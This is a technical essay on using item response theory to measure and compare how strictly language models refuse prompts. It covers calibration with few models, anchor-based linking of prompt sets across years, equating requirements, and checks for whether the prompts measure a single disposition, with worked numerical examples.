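In the example, the conclusion that the new version is stricter depends on the prompt locations. If the fresh prompts lay half a unit lower than the evaluator believed, the new version's θ would be about 0, no different from the old one's. In practice, someone has to estimate the locations from the responses of many language models and place both sets of prompts on the same scale. The confidence intervals above don't account for error in those estimates.

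Multiplying the probabilities in the likelihood also requires local independence, meaning that once θ is given, the response to one item provides no further information about the response to another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that this can fail even for language models with no memory between prompts. Two paraphrases of one request tend to get the same response because they share content. If the 300 fresh prompts were 50 requests in six wordings each, and the version always responded to all six the same way, the true standard error would be about 0.31 instead of 0.13.

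A third assumption, measurement invariance, is that versions with the same θ have the same chance of refusing each item. If a developer trained one version specifically to answer chemistry questions, the old locations of the chemistry prompts would be wrong for that version.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that current AI systems systematically violate such assumptions. IRT treats departures from its formula as random noise, but models respond consistently to rewording, formatting, settings and context. Benchmarks usually contain one wording of each question, so the effect of that wording gets mixed up with the item's location. Jordan's models, for example, became less compliant after a harmless opening question. If an evaluator put such a question before every prompt in the second set, θ would rise even if the version hadn't changed. Like standardisation, IRT adjusts for the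 prompts but not for the judge or the conditions.

Psychometricians sometimes call this kind of scoring "item-free" or "test-free", meaning that any large enough selection of calibrated, well-behaved items should give the same θ, apart from chance. The choice of items still matters. A new prompt has no known location, so nobody can use it to estimate θ until several language models with known θs have answered it. Prompts that test some other behaviour can't measure strictness, even after calibration.

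### Why the zero and the unit are arbitrary

Adding 5 to every θ and every b leaves each difference θ − b unchanged, and therefore every predicted probability too. Doubling every θ and b and halving every a also changes nothing. In general, for any d and any positive c, the replacements

θ → cθ + d, b → cb + d, a → a/c

fit any set of responses exactly as well as the original values, so even unlimited data could not show which is right. Analysts have to choose a zero and a unit by convention. The usual choice, which *CalibratedRubric* also makes, is to give the calibrating models a mean θ of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The Rasch model fixes the unit by setting every a to 1, but its zero remains arbitrary.

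Scores from separate calibrations are therefore not comparable. Suppose one team calibrates a set of prompts on the language models of 2025 and gives an old version a θ of 1.0. Another team calibrates different prompts on the models of 2026 and gives the new version 0.5. Each θ is relative to its own cohort, so the lower score doesn't show that the new version is less strict. If the 2026 models are one unit stricter on average and equally varied, the new version would score 1.5 on the 2025 scale. If they are also less varied, a unit on the 2026 scale is a smaller difference in strictness than a unit on the 2025 scale. The teams need shared prompts or shared models to link the two scales.

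For the same reason, a version with a θ of 2 is not twice as strict as one with a θ of 1, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Readers will probably find θ easier to interpret if the evaluator converts it to an expected refusal rate on a published reference set. In the worked example, the new version would refuse an estimated 79% of the original prompts, compared with 70% for the old one.

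### A calibration of eight safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT models to results from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They describe this as the largest such analysis to date. The benchmarks contain 5,255 items on harmful requests, over-refusal, health questions and truthfulness. Each model answered each item once, at temperature zero, and each benchmark's own judge scored the answers.

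They fitted a separate 2PL to each of the eight benchmarks, so each scale has its own zero and unit. A score of 1 means the model gave the response that the benchmark rewards, which is a refusal on HarmBench but an answer on OR-Bench-Hard, where the requests are benign. A high θ therefore indicates a strict model on HarmBench and a permissive one on OR-Bench-Hard. The judges' errors also affect the scores, including errors from the simple search for set phrases that AdvBench uses.

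When each model answers each item once, the fitted probabilities describe how often models with a given θ refuse an item, not how often one model would refuse it on repeated tries. A model that departs from the prediction on an item may do so every time, in which case repeating the prompt would not make the estimate of its θ much more accurate.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared four IRT models on each benchmark. The Rasch model, which assumes that all items have equal discrimination, was too simple by most measures. Discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and a likelihood-ratio test rejected equal discrimination on all eight. Adding a parameter for a minimum pass rate helped only on HarmBench, and by only one of two criteria. The researchers suggest that HarmBench's judge may be lenient and pass some responses whatever the model does. Adding a fourth parameter,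 for a maximum pass rate, did not help on any benchmark.

The exception was the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters heavily. On that criterion, the Rasch model scored better on seven of the eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty. It may also mean that about 170 models are enough to show that discriminations differ, but not enough to measure each one well.

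Their stability test supports this. They split the models into two random halves, fitted the 2PL to each, and picked the 25 items with the highest discriminations in the first half. In the second half, those items kept on average only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Most of their apparent discrimination was therefore luck, and the drop is another case of regression to the mean. In a small cohort, an item can separate the models perfectly by chance, and its best-fitting discrimination *a* is then infinite.

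To prevent such extremes, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added priors, which pull each item's parameters towards typical values unless the data strongly support others. With priors, the top items kept much more of their discrimination in the other half, 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. An evaluator who uses the 2PL to score a new version will still give the luckiest items too much weight, so it would be sensible to check whether the Rasch model leads to the same conclusion.

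### Calibrating with few models

Exam boards can calibrate their questions on thousands of pupils. In human testing, the usual recommendation for a stable 2PL model is at least 500 test-takers, according to *Asymptotic Standard Errors for Reliability Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2025), while *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gives 200. Most language model evaluations have far fewer test-takers than either figure.

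Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied the consequences by simulation. They used realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks to generate artificial responses under three common IRT models, then compared four ways of estimating the parameters over 18,000 conditions. Classical methods sometimes could not be run on large benchmarks. Methods that could handle the size gave unreliable results for items and rankings when there were few AI models or their abilities did not follow a normal distribution.

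Safety data may well have both problems. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) had data from 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. Closed models passed 78% of the items on average and open-weight models 51%, which suggests that the models form two clusters rather than a single bell curve. Stewart and colleagues fitted their statistical models by variational inference, one of the four methods in the simulations.

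With very few models, the 2PL can fail to converge. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* reports a fit to 15 models that had not converged after two million function evaluations and gave θs from −15.9 to 11.1. Restricting the discriminations didn't help, because the θs and locations grew to compensate. The Rasch model, which has half as many item parameters, converged on the same data and ranked the models in the same order as their raw scores.

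*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It estimated item difficulties from 12 models, then repeated the fit 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. The new difficulties always correlated with the originals at about 0.91 or higher. However, any two of these fits share at least 10 models, so they were bound to agree closely. The split-half test is stricter because its two halves share no models. The correlations are also for difficulties, which are generally easier to estimate than discriminations.

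A cohort can also contain less information than its number of models suggests. Stewart and colleagues note that models from one developer share training pipelines and are not independent test-takers. Of the 192 models in the larger study, 36 are from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the four best-represented developers supply 88. The list includes both GPT-4o mini and a dated snapshot of it. A random split puts Qwen models in both halves, so it can't show whether the item parameters would hold for a model family not used in calibration. A stricter check is to leave out all of one developer's models, recalibrate, and see how far the locations move.

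### Prompts that every model refuses

If every model in the cohort refuses a prompt, the likelihood keeps rising as the prompt's location, b, falls, so b could be anywhere far below the models' locations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items, along with those that no model passed or answered, which left 5,067. On three of the four refusal datasets that Stewart and colleagues considered, the average model passed between 92% and 94% of the items. They concluded that only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, varied enough for this kind of analysis.

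Prompts that every current model refuses don't help compare those models, but they can be important for testing later versions. If these prompts are dropped and a new version answers a bomb-making request that every earlier model refused, a θ estimated from the remaining items won't reflect the change. Evaluators should keep these prompts in the test and report their results separately.

A version's θ can also lie outside the range of the prompts. Suppose the evaluator has 300 prompts, 100 each at −2, −1 and 0, all with a = 1. A version with a θ of 3 would refuse 97.6% of them and one with a θ of 4 would refuse 99.1%, a difference of four or five prompts. The standard error is about 0.6 at θ = 4, compared with 0.13 at θ = 0. If the version refuses all 300, the likelihood keeps increasing with θ, so the estimate is infinite. A prior keeps the estimate finite but then largely determines how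 strict the version appears.

The models Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini but not later flagship models such as Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In a post with the same title as the study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, they say that future models will need their own calibration and validation.

### Equal refusal rates with different scores

Jo and Wilson object that IRT can give two models with equal accuracy different ability scores, which will mislead readers who don't know the theory. The same can happen with refusals. Suppose a test has 200 prompts, all located at 0, of which half have a = 2 and half have a = 0.5. Version A refuses 70 of the prompts with a = 2 and 30 of the others, while version B does the reverse. Both refuse half the prompts, but the 2PL gives A a θ of 0.29 and B a θ of −0.29. With this many prompts, the gap is about four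 times its standard error.

Jo and Wilson argue that the plain refusal rate, like IRT, rests on a theory, namely that every prompt is equally informative. They don't consider any theory strictly better than the others, and they want evaluators to state and justify the one they use.

But neither number should be trusted in this example. Under the 2PL, the expected refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts always rises with θ, so two versions with the same true rate must have the same θ. At a θ of 0.29, version A should refuse about 54 of the less sharp prompts, but it refused only 30. That shortfall is nearly five standard errors, so the 2PL doesn't fit version A, and it fits version B no better. The versions differ in something besides overall strictness, so it makes sense to find out what distinguishes the two groups of prompts.

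Versions that answer different prompts can refuse at the same rate and correctly receive different θs. A version that refuses 40% of the prompts at 0, 1 and 2 has a θ of about 0.5, while one that refuses 40% of the prompts at −2, −1 and 0 has a θ of about −1.5.

### When both too much and too little are wrong

The 2PL suits refusals because a stricter version is more likely to refuse. It is less well suited to scoring the quality of a response. When a question calls for a safe partial answer, a lax version fails by giving the hazardous details and a strict one by refusing. If the evaluator scores only success or failure, the 2PL will give both versions a similarly low θ, although they have opposite faults.

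Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a model for tendencies of this kind, which they call propensities. Each item has a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)).

The first logistic curve lowers the chance of success when the propensity is too low, and the second lowers it when the propensity is too high, so the chance rises and then falls as the propensity increases. The constant A makes success certain at the midpoint of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also make the curves steeper for narrow bands, so that the chance of success at either limit stays close to 50%. For a band from −1 to 1 with an initial slope of 1, the chance of success is 100% at θ = 0, 57% at θ = 1 and 7% at θ = 2. If the upper limit moves to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary 2PL.

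They illustrate the width of a band with a system that prefers red objects and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference will. An evaluator can't tell which way a version erred from one item with a two-sided band, because the curve is symmetrical, and so needs items with different bands.

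Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read each item and assign the limits of its band on a scale from −3 to 3, using written descriptions of each level. This avoids the problems of small and related cohorts because the bands aren't estimated from the responses of many models, and the descriptions give the scale a fixed meaning. They tested four propensities, including risk aversion, on six families of language models, using prompts to shift the models in either direction. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks.

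The approach depends on how accurately a language model can assign the bands. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) published 8,376 items for 28 propensities in a follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, and had GPT-5.1 rate them without seeing the intended bands. Its ratings matched both limits of the intended band exactly for 31% of the items and came within one level on both for 83%. An error of one level is large on a seven-level scale, particularly when the aim is to detect a modest change between versions. Refusal strictness is not among the 28 propensities, and every intended band extends to one end of the scale, so the battery does not test items on which both extremes fail.

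## Linking prompt sets through shared prompts or shared models

Scores from separate calibrations aren't comparable, so an old version with a θ of 0.5 in one team's 2025 calibration may be stricter or laxer than a new version with a θ of 0.2 in another team's 2026 calibration. To compare the versions, an evaluator has to link the two scales, which requires the calibrations to share prompts or models.

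If the IRT model fits, the conversion from one scale to the other is a straight line, as Cook and Eignor explain in *IRT Equating Methods*:

θ₁ = A·θ₂ + B, b₁ = A·b₂ + B, a₁ = a₂/A.

The subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the first and second scales. A changes the unit and B moves the zero point. Under the Rasch model, A is 1, so the evaluator only has to estimate the shift B.

### An example with three shared prompts

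Prompts that appear in both sets are called anchor items. Here are the locations of three of them, each estimated once in 2025 and once in 2026.

| Anchor | Location in 2025 | Location in 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The prompts are the same, so the simplest explanation is that the 2026 cohort is stricter by 0.6 on average. Each prompt's location is relative to its cohort's mean, so a stricter cohort makes every prompt look easier to refuse. Adding the shift B of 0.6 to the new version's θ of 0.2 gives 0.8 on the 2025 scale. The new version is therefore stricter than the old one, although its θ was lower before the shift was added.

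Suppose the third anchor had a location of 1.7 in 2026, perhaps because several developers had trained their models to answer that request. The differences are then 0.6, 0.6 and −0.6, so their mean is 0.2 and their median is still 0.6. The new version's θ becomes 0.4 with the mean, which makes it look laxer than the old version, and 0.8 with the median, which makes it look stricter.

The median is the better choice if most of the anchors are stable. With only three, the evaluator can't be sure of that, because the data would look the same if only the third anchor were stable and the other two had moved. Tests for unstable anchors exist, but they work better with more anchors. The median is also slightly less precise than the mean when all the anchors are stable. If the errors are normally distributed, its standard error is about 16% larger than the mean's with three anchors and about 25%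 larger with many.

### Different models with shared prompts

Educational testers call this arrangement the nonequivalent groups with anchor test (NEAT) design. The groups are "nonequivalent" because one may be more able, or here stricter, than the other, and the anchors measure the difference. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) traces the design to 1941, when the SAT, the US college admissions test, used anchors for this purpose.

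The weakness of this design is that neither group of models takes the other's test, so nobody sees how the 2025 models would have responded to the prompts that only the 2026 models received. *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking* (von Davier and Liu, 2006), a collection of studies from five testing programmes, points out that every method for this design therefore needs assumptions that the data can't test.

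IRT linking assumes that the anchors keep the same locations and discriminations in both groups, apart from the change of scale. An evaluator can notice if one anchor moves relative to the others, but not if they all move together. Suppose the 2025 team published its anchors and developers then trained their models to refuse those prompts. All three locations could drop by 0.6 even if the models were no stricter on anything else, and the table above would look the same. Keeping the anchors private reduces this risk.

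### The same models on both sets

An evaluator can also have the same models answer both prompt sets, which then don't need any prompts in common. In exams for people, this needs fewer test-takers than using separate groups and lets the testers check how closely scores on the two tests agree. But Moses notes that it only works if fatigue, learning and test order don't affect the results, and it is often unrealistic to ask people to sit two exams.

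Language models largely avoid these problems. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, observe that models have no fatigue or practice effects. If each prompt starts a new conversation and the model's weights are fixed, an old version that is still available can take a new test without having learned from the old one. Pupils called back by an exam board after a year would be older and already familiar with the format. The evaluator still has to use the original settings and switch off any feature that lets the model remember earlier conversations.

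Running old models on the new prompts is safer than running new models on the old prompts, because the new models may have seen those prompts in training.

If the old version is still available, the evaluator can run it on the new set and compare the two versions prompt by prompt. Linking is useful when the old version is no longer available but other models from the same calibration are. Models with downloadable weights are good candidates, because a developer can't withdraw copies that people already have. The arithmetic is the same as with shared prompts. If three such models have θs of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.3 on the 2025 scale and −0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 on the 2026 scale, the shift is again 0.6. If each θ has a standard error of 0.13, which requires roughly 300 well-placed prompts, the shift has a standard error of about 0.11.

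Li and colleagues used shared models to calibrate large benchmarks for adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses each question based on the answers so far. Fitting an IRT model to thousands of questions at once was too slow, so they divided each benchmark into subsets of at least 100 questions, calibrated each subset separately, and linked the results through the shared models. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they divided 5,600 questions into 50 subsets and used 3,467 models. Their adaptive test needed an average of 41 questions to estimate a model's θ, with an average error of 0.157 relative to the estimate from the full set.

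Linking was easy here because every model answered every question. As Cook and Eignor explain, if the same group answers both sets and each calibration gives that group a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the scales already agree apart from estimation error. The results therefore don't show how well a link works when only a handful of old models connect two years. Li and colleagues' test on ARC, a set of science questions, is a better guide. They calibrated the questions on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tried them on 322 later ones. At the strictest precision setting, the average error in θ was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random.

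### No prompts or models in common

Without any overlap, the evaluator has to assume that either the models or the prompts are equivalent on average. If the evaluator assumed that the 2025 and 2026 models were equally strict, the shift in the example would be 0 instead of 0.6, and the new version would wrongly appear laxer than the old one, an error the evaluator could not detect from the data.

Random assignment can justify such an assumption. Exam boards often give two forms of a test to random halves of the same group of pupils. An evaluator could likewise divide 50 current models at random between two prompt sets, but with so few models the halves could easily differ. If the models' θs have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two halves' means has a standard error of 0.28. Having all 50 models answer both sets would be more precise.

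Random assignment of prompts is more practical. An evaluator can write one large pool of prompts and draw each year's set from it at random. Any difference in average difficulty between the sets is then due to chance, and the evaluator can estimate its likely size. Moses reports that the makers of the Army Alpha, the US Army's intelligence test in the First World War, assigned questions to alternate forms at random, checked their difficulty, and treated scores on the forms that passed as interchangeable. Writing new prompts to the same specification is a weaker basis for comparison, because two prompts can match on topic and still differ greatly in how often models refuse them.

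### Estimating the unit as well as the shift

Under the 2PL, the evaluator has to estimate A as well as B. The mean-mean method divides the anchors' average discrimination in the second calibration by their average in the first. The mean-sigma method uses the spread of their locations instead:

A = SD(b₁)/SD(b₂), B = mean(b₁) − A · mean(b₂).

Cook and Eignor give an example with 20 shared questions. The questions' locations have a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 1.06 in the first calibration, and a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.97 in the second. This gives A = 1.09 and B = 0.29, so a θ of 1 on the second scale becomes 1.38 on the first.

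Extreme locations have a large effect on a standard deviation, so a single unusual prompt can easily distort mean-sigma linking. In the three-anchor example with the unusual value of 1.7, the method gives A = 0.55 and B = 0.24. That one prompt nearly halves the unit, and the new version's θ becomes 0.36.

Characteristic-curve methods compare the predicted chances of refusal instead of the parameters. Every prompt has a curve that gives the chance of refusal at each θ. For trial values of A and B, a computer converts the anchors' second set of parameters to the first scale and measures the gaps between the two sets of curves. It then searches for the A and B that make the gaps smallest. Haebara's method (1980) minimises

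Σ_k Σ_j [p_j(θ_k; a₁ⱼ, b₁ⱼ) − p_j(θ_k; a₂ⱼ/A, A·b₂ⱼ + B)]²,

where j runs over the anchors and k over a grid of θ values. The Stocking–Lord method (1983) adds up the anchors' curves before it squares the gap:

Σ_k [Σ_j p_j(θ_k; a₁ⱼ, b₁ⱼ) − Σ_j p_j(θ_k; a₂ⱼ/A, A·b₂ⱼ + B)]².

It therefore matches the expected number of refusals, and opposite errors on two prompts can cancel out. Haebara's method matches each prompt separately.

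Curves are more stable than parameters because quite different parameters can produce similar curves. In Briggs's tutorial *IRT Equating using mirt*, which uses simulated exam data, one easy anchor had an estimated location of −0.9 in the first calibration and −3.3 in the second. After Stocking–Lord linking, the locations were still 0.8 apart, but the predicted chances of a correct answer differed by only about 6 percentage points for test-takers with a θ of 0 and about 2 points for those with a θ of 1.

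But these methods can't correct for an anchor whose difficulty has really changed. In the three-anchor example, if every discrimination and A are held at 1, both characteristic-curve methods give a shift of about 0.2, close to the mean. An evaluator still has to look for anchors whose shifts differ from the rest.

### Calibrating both sets together or fixing the anchors

If the individual responses are available for both sets, the evaluator doesn't need to calculate A and B. Concurrent calibration fits one IRT model to all the responses and treats prompts that an AI model never received as missing data. Each anchor gets a single location and discrimination, which places all the prompts and AI models on one scale. The evaluator has to let the two cohorts have different means and spreads, because otherwise the fit would treat them as equally strict.

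Fixed-parameter calibration keeps the anchors' parameters at their original values and estimates parameters only for the new prompts and the new cohort of models. It requires the old parameters but not the old responses, and it leaves published θ estimates unchanged.

Briggs compared these approaches on two 20-question tests with 10 questions in common. A separate group of 500 simulated students took each test, and the second group was more able and varied less in ability than the first. The table gives each method's estimate of the second group's mean and standard deviation on the first group's scale.

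| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Mean-mean | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Mean-sigma | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Stocking–Lord | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Fixed anchors | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Concurrent | 0.50 | 0.72 |

All five methods got the mean roughly right, but mean-sigma badly underestimated the spread because a few easy anchors had extreme locations in the second calibration. The results come from a single simulated data set, so the small differences between the other methods mean little. Briggs warns that results can be noisy even with 10 anchors and 500 students, more test-takers than most language model evaluations have.

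In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues compared concurrent and fixed-parameter calibration on real results from about 400 language models. They added benchmarks one at a time, selected up to 200 anchor questions from each, and used a model's answers to the anchors to predict its score on the full benchmark. The two methods were almost equally accurate. With 100 anchors per benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.94 for both methods on one suite of six benchmarks. As the suite grew, fixed-parameter calibration kept using the same amount of resources, while concurrent calibration needed more and more.

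The choice therefore depends mainly on what the evaluator has and whether old scores need to stay the same:

| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Only locations available, equal discriminations | Mean shift, or median if an anchor looks unstable |
| Only locations and discriminations available | Haebara or Stocking–Lord |
| All responses available, old scores may change | Concurrent calibration |
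| Old scores must stay the same | Fixed anchor parameters |

A concurrent fit suits a single retrospective study. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), for example, used one to put models from successive half-years on a common scale. Fixing the anchors is better when later data are sparse. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) first fitted a group of anchor benchmarks alone, then held them fixed so that recent benchmarks with few results could not distort the link between periods. However, any error in the first calibration stays in every later score.

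### How many anchors, and which ones

According to Moses, the traditional advice is to use at least 20 anchors or 20% of the test. Three is too few because the standard error of the shift grows as the number of anchors falls. Under the Rasch model, this error is roughly √(8/(N·n)) if N models in each cohort answer n anchors once and each has about an even chance of refusing.

| Anchors | 25 models in each cohort | 100 models in each cohort |
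|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

A shift of 0.33 changes a refusal rate near 50% by about 8 percentage points, so a link through three anchors and 25 models can create a sizeable false change or hide a real one. The real errors will be larger, because many prompts won't be near 50% for every model.

The anchors' true locations also shift slightly between cohorts. If these shifts are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error with n anchors can't fall below 0.4/√n, however many models take part. That minimum is 0.23 with three anchors and 0.09 with 20, so adding anchors helps even when an evaluator can't find more models.

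Results from Habba and colleagues suggest that using too few reference models is also a problem. On the suite of six benchmarks, predictions were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable at around 100. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, 25 were enough. On the suite of six, the ranking predicted from 25 anchors per benchmark correlated at 0.88 with the actual one, compared with 0.82 for a simple average over 25 random questions. These figures measure how well anchors predict benchmark scores, which is related to the error in a link but not the same.

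Habba and colleagues got much larger errors when they chose the prompts with the highest discriminations as anchors than when they chose anchors from across the whole range of difficulty and discrimination. The highest discrimination estimates also tend to be the most inflated by chance, especially when few models were tested. Moses advises that anchors should have about the same average difficulty as the full test, though not necessarily the same spread.

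Prompts that every model refuses make poor anchors because their locations on the scale are almost impossible to estimate. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) builds a reusable anchor set and keeps only items on which at least one model in its panel has a success rate between 20% and 80%. It also generates new items for models outside the anchors' range and attaches these items to the same scale.

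The anchors should have the same mix of topics as the full set. Suppose half of the prompts concern weapons and half concern fraud, and the newer cohort is 0.6 stricter on weapons but unchanged on fraud. If all the anchors concern weapons, the estimated shift will be 0.6, whereas a balanced set would give about 0.3. The judge and test conditions for the anchors must also be the same in both years, or the estimate will include the effects of any changes in them.

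### When linked scores are interchangeable

Any two sets of numbers can be put on one scale, but that doesn't make them equivalent. Psychometricians use "equating" only for links so strong that a score from one test can replace a score from the other for any purpose. Moses lists six requirements for equating, given here as they would apply to refusals.

| Requirement | Meaning for two prompt sets |
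|---|---|
| Same construct | Both sets measure the same disposition |
| Same conditions | Both use the same judge, settings and instructions |
| Equal and high reliability | Both measure strictness equally well, and precisely |
| Equity | A developer who knew a version's θ would have no reason to prefer either set |
| Population invariance | The conversion is the same whichever models the evaluator uses to estimate it |
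| Symmetry | Converting a score to the other scale and back returns the original score |

Moses calls these requirements aspirational because real tests rarely meet them perfectly. The psychometrician Frederic Lord went further, concluding that observed scores on tests of different difficulty can't strictly be equated, an "awkward conclusion" quoted by Cook and Eignor. Strong test-takers can hit the ceiling of an easy test but not of a hard one, so the two tests can't be equally reliable for everyone.

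OpenAI's move from Standard to Production prompts is an extreme case. For non-violent illicit requests, ChatGPT agent and o3 scored nearly the same on the Standard prompts but almost 9 points apart on the Production prompts, and no formula could convert two nearly identical scores into two such different ones. Cook and Eignor warn that equating can adjust for minor differences in difficulty but not for large differences in difficulty, reliability or content.

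Weaker links can still be useful. A concordance matches the score distributions of two similar tests, such as the SAT and the ACT, two US admissions exams. A prediction uses one score to give the best guess of the other, and it isn't symmetric. If two tests have a correlation of 0.8, a model one standard deviation above average on one test is predicted to score 0.8 standard deviations above average on the other. Predicting back from 0.8 gives 0.64, not the original 1. Moses cites a rule that testers should publish a concordance only if the tests have a correlation of at least 0.866, because at that level knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other.

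Population invariance is the requirement that evaluators can check most directly. They estimate the link separately for several groups of models and see whether the results agree. A common summary is the root mean squared difference,

RMSD(x) = √(Σ w_g · [e_g(x) − e(x)]²) / σ,

where e(x) is the converted score using all models, e_g(x) is the converted score using group g alone, w_g is the group's weight and σ is the standard deviation of scores on the target scale. Suppose the shift is 0.9 among one developer's models and 0.3 among everyone else's, with equal weights and a pooled shift of 0.6. If σ is 1, the RMSD is 0.3. Moses notes a criticism that such averages can hide how far apart two groups are, which here is 0.6. A version with a θ of 0.2 would get 1.1 from one group's link and 0.5 from the other's.

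This check matters most when the linking models differ from the versions the evaluator wants to compare. According to Moses, some of the most serious problems in practice arise when testers estimate a link in one group and apply it to another. Small open-weight models are convenient for linking because they stay available, but a link based on them may not hold for a leading commercial model with different safety training. A sensible precaution is to leave out each developer's models in turn and report how much the shift changes.

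### Joining whole benchmarks

Evaluators often have only a model's total score on each benchmark, not its responses to individual prompts. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, showed that shared models can link whole benchmarks as well. They treat a benchmark almost as if it were a single item:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible combinations, but it was enough because many models had taken several benchmarks. Two models that never took the same benchmark can then be compared through others that connect them.

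The research institute Epoch AI uses a version of this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. On the index's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to enter the index, because scores near 0 or 1 are weak evidence of how capable it is.

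The ECI provides a much weaker link than equating does, because its benchmarks test different skills and outside sources often run them under different conditions. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, so a link estimated from one developer's models might differ from one estimated from another developer's. They also note that splitting a benchmark in half would double its weight, even though the data would be the same. The ECI probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models do well on them yet.

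Epoch AI refits everything together, so a model's score can change slightly even when its own results haven't, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. An evaluator who quotes an ECI score should therefore give the date. Scores from similar indices aren't directly comparable. *Messier* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to a different mix of benchmarks and compared its ranking of AI models, but not its scores, with Epoch AI's.

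The same approach can be tried on refusal rates. Jordan's six models were all tested on FalseReject and OR-Bench-Hard, which both measure how often a model refuses safe requests. On average, their log odds of refusal were 0.76 higher on FalseReject than on OR-Bench-Hard. The table shows each model's predicted refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, calculated from its rate on FalseReject and the average log-odds gap between the two sets for the other five models.

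| Model | FalseReject | OR-Bench-Hard, predicted | OR-Bench-Hard, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 45.2% | 26.9% | 32.8% |
| Opus 5 | 15.7% | 8.4% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.2% | 7.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 14.0% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 36.7% | 20.5% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.3% | 15.4% | 9.9% |

The predictions are off by about 4 points on average, while the unadjusted FalseReject rates are off by about 11. Linking removes most of the difference between the benchmarks, but the remaining errors are too large for it to detect a change of a few points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol refuse at almost the same rate on FalseReject, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro refuses about twice as often on OR-Bench-Hard. No single conversion between the two benchmarks could predict both results, and adding more prompts of the same kinds probably wouldn't help.

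## Checking whether the prompts measure one disposition

FalseReject and OR-Bench-Hard may be hard to link because they measure partly different dispositions. Linking methods assume that both item sets measure the same disposition. If they don't, the calculation still produces a θ for every version, but a difference between two θs no longer shows that a disposition changed.

### A score that moves while both traits stay the same

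Suppose models differ in two traits, strictness about danger (D) and strictness about copyright (C). Some prompts test both, such as a request to type out a chapter of a commercial lock-picking manual. In the old set, the log odds that a version refuses a prompt are 0.8D + 0.2C. Copyright matters more in the new set, where the log odds are 0.4D + 0.6C. The calibrating models average 0 on both traits, so every prompt in both sets has a location of 0.

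An evaluator who assumes a single trait will read these log odds as θ. Suppose the old and new versions both have D = 1 and C = −1. The old version gets a θ of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and refuses 65% of its prompts. The new version looks much laxer, with a θ of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and a refusal rate of 45%, although neither trait has changed.

The table shows the θ that each set would give to versions with three different profiles.

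| D | C | θ from old set | θ from new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Changing the prompt set lowers θ by 0.8 for a version with the first profile and raises it by 0.8 for one with the second, so no single shift could correct both. If the evaluator linked the sets through models with equal D and C, the estimated shift would be zero and would not reveal the problem. Reweighting by topic wouldn't help, because responses to each prompt depend on both traits.

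### How to look for more than one trait

The checks need a table of responses with a row for each model and a column for each item. Overall scores are not enough. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) notes that the professional standards for educational and psychological testing call for evidence about a test's internal structure whenever someone interprets a single overall score as a meaningful summary.

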